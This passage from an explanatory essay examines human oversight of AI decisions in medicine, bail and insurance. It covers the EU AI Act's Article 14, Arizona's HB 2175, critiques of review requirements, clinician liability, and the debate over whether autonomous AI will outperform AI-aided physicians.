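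Article 14 does not specify how to measure reviewers' performance or set a minimum standard, though a regulator could read "effectively" as requiring proof that they catch errors. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment would have met most of the article's conditions, yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make their probability estimates more accurate on average.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires developers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the organisations that use the system. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but it can't control how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist. A breach would also be hard to prove, because a regulator would often need to know what the right decision was. Researchers face the same problem with defendants whom judges detained, because they can't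 observe what those defendants would have done if released.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier mention the opposite tendency, aversion to algorithms, as one of several the Act leaves out. This omission matters because most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges seem to have done harm by overriding the algorithm, and a warning about automation bias might have led them to override it even more.

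Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could also require organisations to test their reviewers. The Act already requires hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and keep logs, which could supply some of the data for these tests.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Article 14 does not mention time, although the "support" in Article 26 might include it. Even a reviewer who has all four can be poor at telling right advice from wrong.

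### Independent judgment on insurance denials

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, applies when a health plan wants to refuse a claim, or a request to approve care in advance, because the care is not medically necessary. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* reports that a medical director must first review the case individually using independent medical judgment, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with a commercial interest in how health plans handle claims.

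The law requires review only of denials, so in this review the director can approve care that the software would have refused but can't refuse care that it would have approved. A careless director therefore leaves patients no worse off than the software alone would. If the director wrongly overrides a denial, the plan pays for care the patient did not need.

The law's weak point is the word "solely", because a director who glances at a file and agrees with the software could claim to have used independent judgment. In the health plans Knight describes, software produces thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers check the difficult ones and approve the rest as a batch, and the record shows only a name and a time.

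A regulator could check how often directors overturn recommendations to deny care, and how often patients win appeals against the denials that directors let stand. If directors almost never disagreed but patients often won on appeal, the review would probably be a formality. According to Knight, the law does not require these figures.

### How a review requirement can protect a bad tool

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such requirements can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. The promise of a human reviewer still makes a tool look safe, so an agency can adopt one it could not otherwise defend. When the tool fails, the person who used it tends to get the blame, rather than those who chose it.

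The bail studies give this argument mixed support. In the mid-Atlantic city, reviewers performed badly, but the algorithm was better than most of them, so their presence was not hiding a bad tool. In Wisconsin, the judge protected defendants by rejecting about half of the tool's cash bail recommendations, many of which seem to have been unnecessary. But by correcting many of a tool's mistakes, a judge can also make it easier for a court to keep using a badly chosen cutoff.

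Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. This proposal directly addresses the gap in the AI Act and the Arizona law.

It would also be hard for a small court to carry out, since even the large mid-Atlantic study gave imprecise estimates for individual judges. A court could use evidence from elsewhere, but the different results in Wisconsin show that this is risky.

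Rawan Abulibdeh and others make a similar complaint about medicine in a *Lancet* viewpoint. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), they argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to quick approvals that reassure people more than they protect them. That seems too strong for the French pathologists and the dermatology physicians, who rejected wrong advice far more often than chance. But both groups were in experiments, and clinicians with patients waiting may do worse.

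### The cost to a doctor of disagreeing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI advice. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They object that it makes busy clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't see.

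They give the example of a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI flags as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's reading, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

This could change a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed cancer brings the doctor 50 units of blame and an unnecessary biopsy brings 1. A doctor who wants to minimise blame will order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%. If overriding an AI doubles the blame for a missed cancer, the threshold falls to 1%. A patient whose chance of cancer is 1.5%, after the doctor has taken the AI's opinion into account, will then have a biopsy only because the doctor fears the extra blame.

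This pressure is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so it makes doctors agree more often without making them better at spotting the AI's errors. Albright gives a similar explanation for why Kentucky judges followed a recommendation, except that in their case the recommendation lowered the blame for agreeing with it.

In a 2026 experiment on how jurors might assign that blame, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a problem that an AI flagged. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups of jurors were about equal in size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

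The jurors may have taken the second reading as a sign of care. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's result. But reading each scan twice would take more of the radiologists' time, and more than half of the jurors still faulted radiologists who had done so. Radiologists who know they may be blamed have good reason to accept AI flags they doubt. The experiment measured jurors' opinions, so it doesn't show how much radiologists change their decisions.

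The pressure could grow as AI improves. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is so well established that a court could reasonably expect a doctor to consider it. After that point, a doctor could face blame for ignoring the tool as well as for overriding it. They also argue that oversight requires independence from the AI, which is harder to maintain if disagreeing with it is legally risky.

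*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the law professor Nicholson Price proposes that hospitals and regulators define clear, limited roles for clinicians who oversee AI and support them with training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision. He is partly concerned about places with few clinicians, where careful review is least realistic.

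### The argument that AI alone will soon do better

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not those physicians use AI, in gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, choosing treatments and managing chronic disease. Their opinion piece, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of medicine by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

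They begin by claiming that AI already matches or beats physicians on all five tasks. The table gives some of their evidence, as reported in Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Task | AI | Physicians | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint (share rated favourably) | 97% | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% | 159 simulated consultations |
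| Ranking the right diagnosis first | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for the AI, 302 of them for physicians |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days | Randomised trial with patients |

The differences are large, but the comparisons may not be entirely fair to physicians. In another study, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The insulin trial involved real patients, but a voice assistant can check on someone far more often than a clinic can. More frequent contact could explain part of the difference even if the AI's judgment was no better.

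Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who try to correct it will make the results worse. They cite the pooled experiments in which people working with a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. They also expect physicians to distrust good advice and to lose skill as they rely on AI. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of distrust in algorithms have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. Emanuel and his co-authors base their prediction about lost skill partly on colonoscopy research, where the evidence conflicts.

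This step is plausible on average but doesn't follow for every task. Physicians who know something the AI does not, or who catch rare but deadly mistakes, could lower overall accuracy and still prevent harm. The French pathologists, for example, outperformed a slightly more accurate AI, though in a small test. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

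The paper's last premise is that AI will keep improving. Most of the studies predate models that reason at length before they answer, and many tested models that had not been set up for the medical task. The paper therefore gives little weight to a review that found no clear advantage for AI, in which 80 of the 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT.

Much of the paper's own evidence also comes from models that are now out of date, as epocrates notes. There is some reason to give an old model's wins more weight than its losses, because a newer model would probably win too but would not necessarily lose. But this makes the claim hard to test, since anyone can dismiss an unfavourable result as out of date. Some studies published since 2024 still found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including in cases with unusual features.

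Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the prediction. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

### Simulated patients and real ones

According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that several of the cited studies are simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some don't support the conclusion. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his prediction is about the next four. That is a fair reason to expect better models, but it doesn't answer Whyte's objection, because a better score on simulated patients wouldn't show how well the AI does with real ones.

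An Oxford study adds to this doubt, finding that language models diagnosed cases much less accurately when lay people described the problem than when researchers supplied a written case. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, a post by the physician Robert Wachter (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. They argue that a person with the worst headache of their life would say so, while a participant might type only "bad headache". This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the 159 consultations they offer as contrary evidence, which used actors instead of real patients.

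Better evidence for removing the reviewer comes from a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. The AI's recommendations were better than the physicians'. This result counters the claim that AI beats physicians only on tidy written cases. However, the study compared recommendations, not patient outcomes, and some physicians may not have read the AI's advice.

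Better recommendations don't always lead to better health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians who had AI support, so Emanuel could answer that they did not make good use of the advice. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the health of real patients treated by AI alone with that of patients treated by physicians who use AI.

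Current rules do not yet accommodate such a trial, let alone routine care without a reviewer. Liability law assumes that a person is supervising, and insurers can pay only for treatment that a clinician provided. In the week the *JAMA* article appeared, the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

### Reasons for review that don't depend on accuracy

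Whyte also argues that medicine is more than the tasks in these studies. The American Medical Association's framework, published with the Digital Medicine Society, lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a physician's lasting duties. Wachter agrees that physicians may sometimes interfere with a good AI, but thinks patients will still value what else physicians offer. Both positions support keeping a physician with the patient, but that physician need not be able to override every AI recommendation. A hospital could let an AI choose a drug dose and still have a doctor explain the treatment and discuss the patient's fears.

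Accountability is a better reason to keep a person involved, but that person doesn't have to be the clinician at the bedside. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes three levels at which people can govern a medical AI: national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that adopts it and the clinician who uses it. A hospital director who chooses the tool, checks its results and can withdraw it has more control over its average performance than a doctor who sees one output at a time. If the law held that director and the developer responsible, doctors would have less reason to agree with the AI out of fear of liability.

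Appeals are a stronger reason to keep human review. Suppose 5% of the denials made by an insurer's software are wrong. To correct more errors than they introduce, a reviewer who checks every denial must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a given wrong denial as a given right one. If patients mostly appeal when something has gone wrong, 40% of the appealed denials might be wrong. A reviewer who checks only appeals would then need to be just over 1.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong denial as a right one. Patients can also supply facts that the software lacked.

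A reviewer could therefore do harm by checking every denial but still be useful for hearing appeals. Relying on appeals, however, gives no protection to people who are too ill or too poorly informed to file one. Those who do appeal need to know why they were denied, and the AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation. Knight adds that insurers often can't reconstruct the data and rules behind an old decision, which would make a fair appeal difficult even with a capable reviewer.

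Consent is another reason. A patient may want a person to make a serious decision even after learning that the software is more accurate, and a hospital can respect that choice without claiming that the person will be more accurate. But the patient has to know what the reviewer does. Someone who agrees to AI-assisted care because "a doctor checks every result" has not given informed consent if the doctor approves nearly everything in a few seconds.
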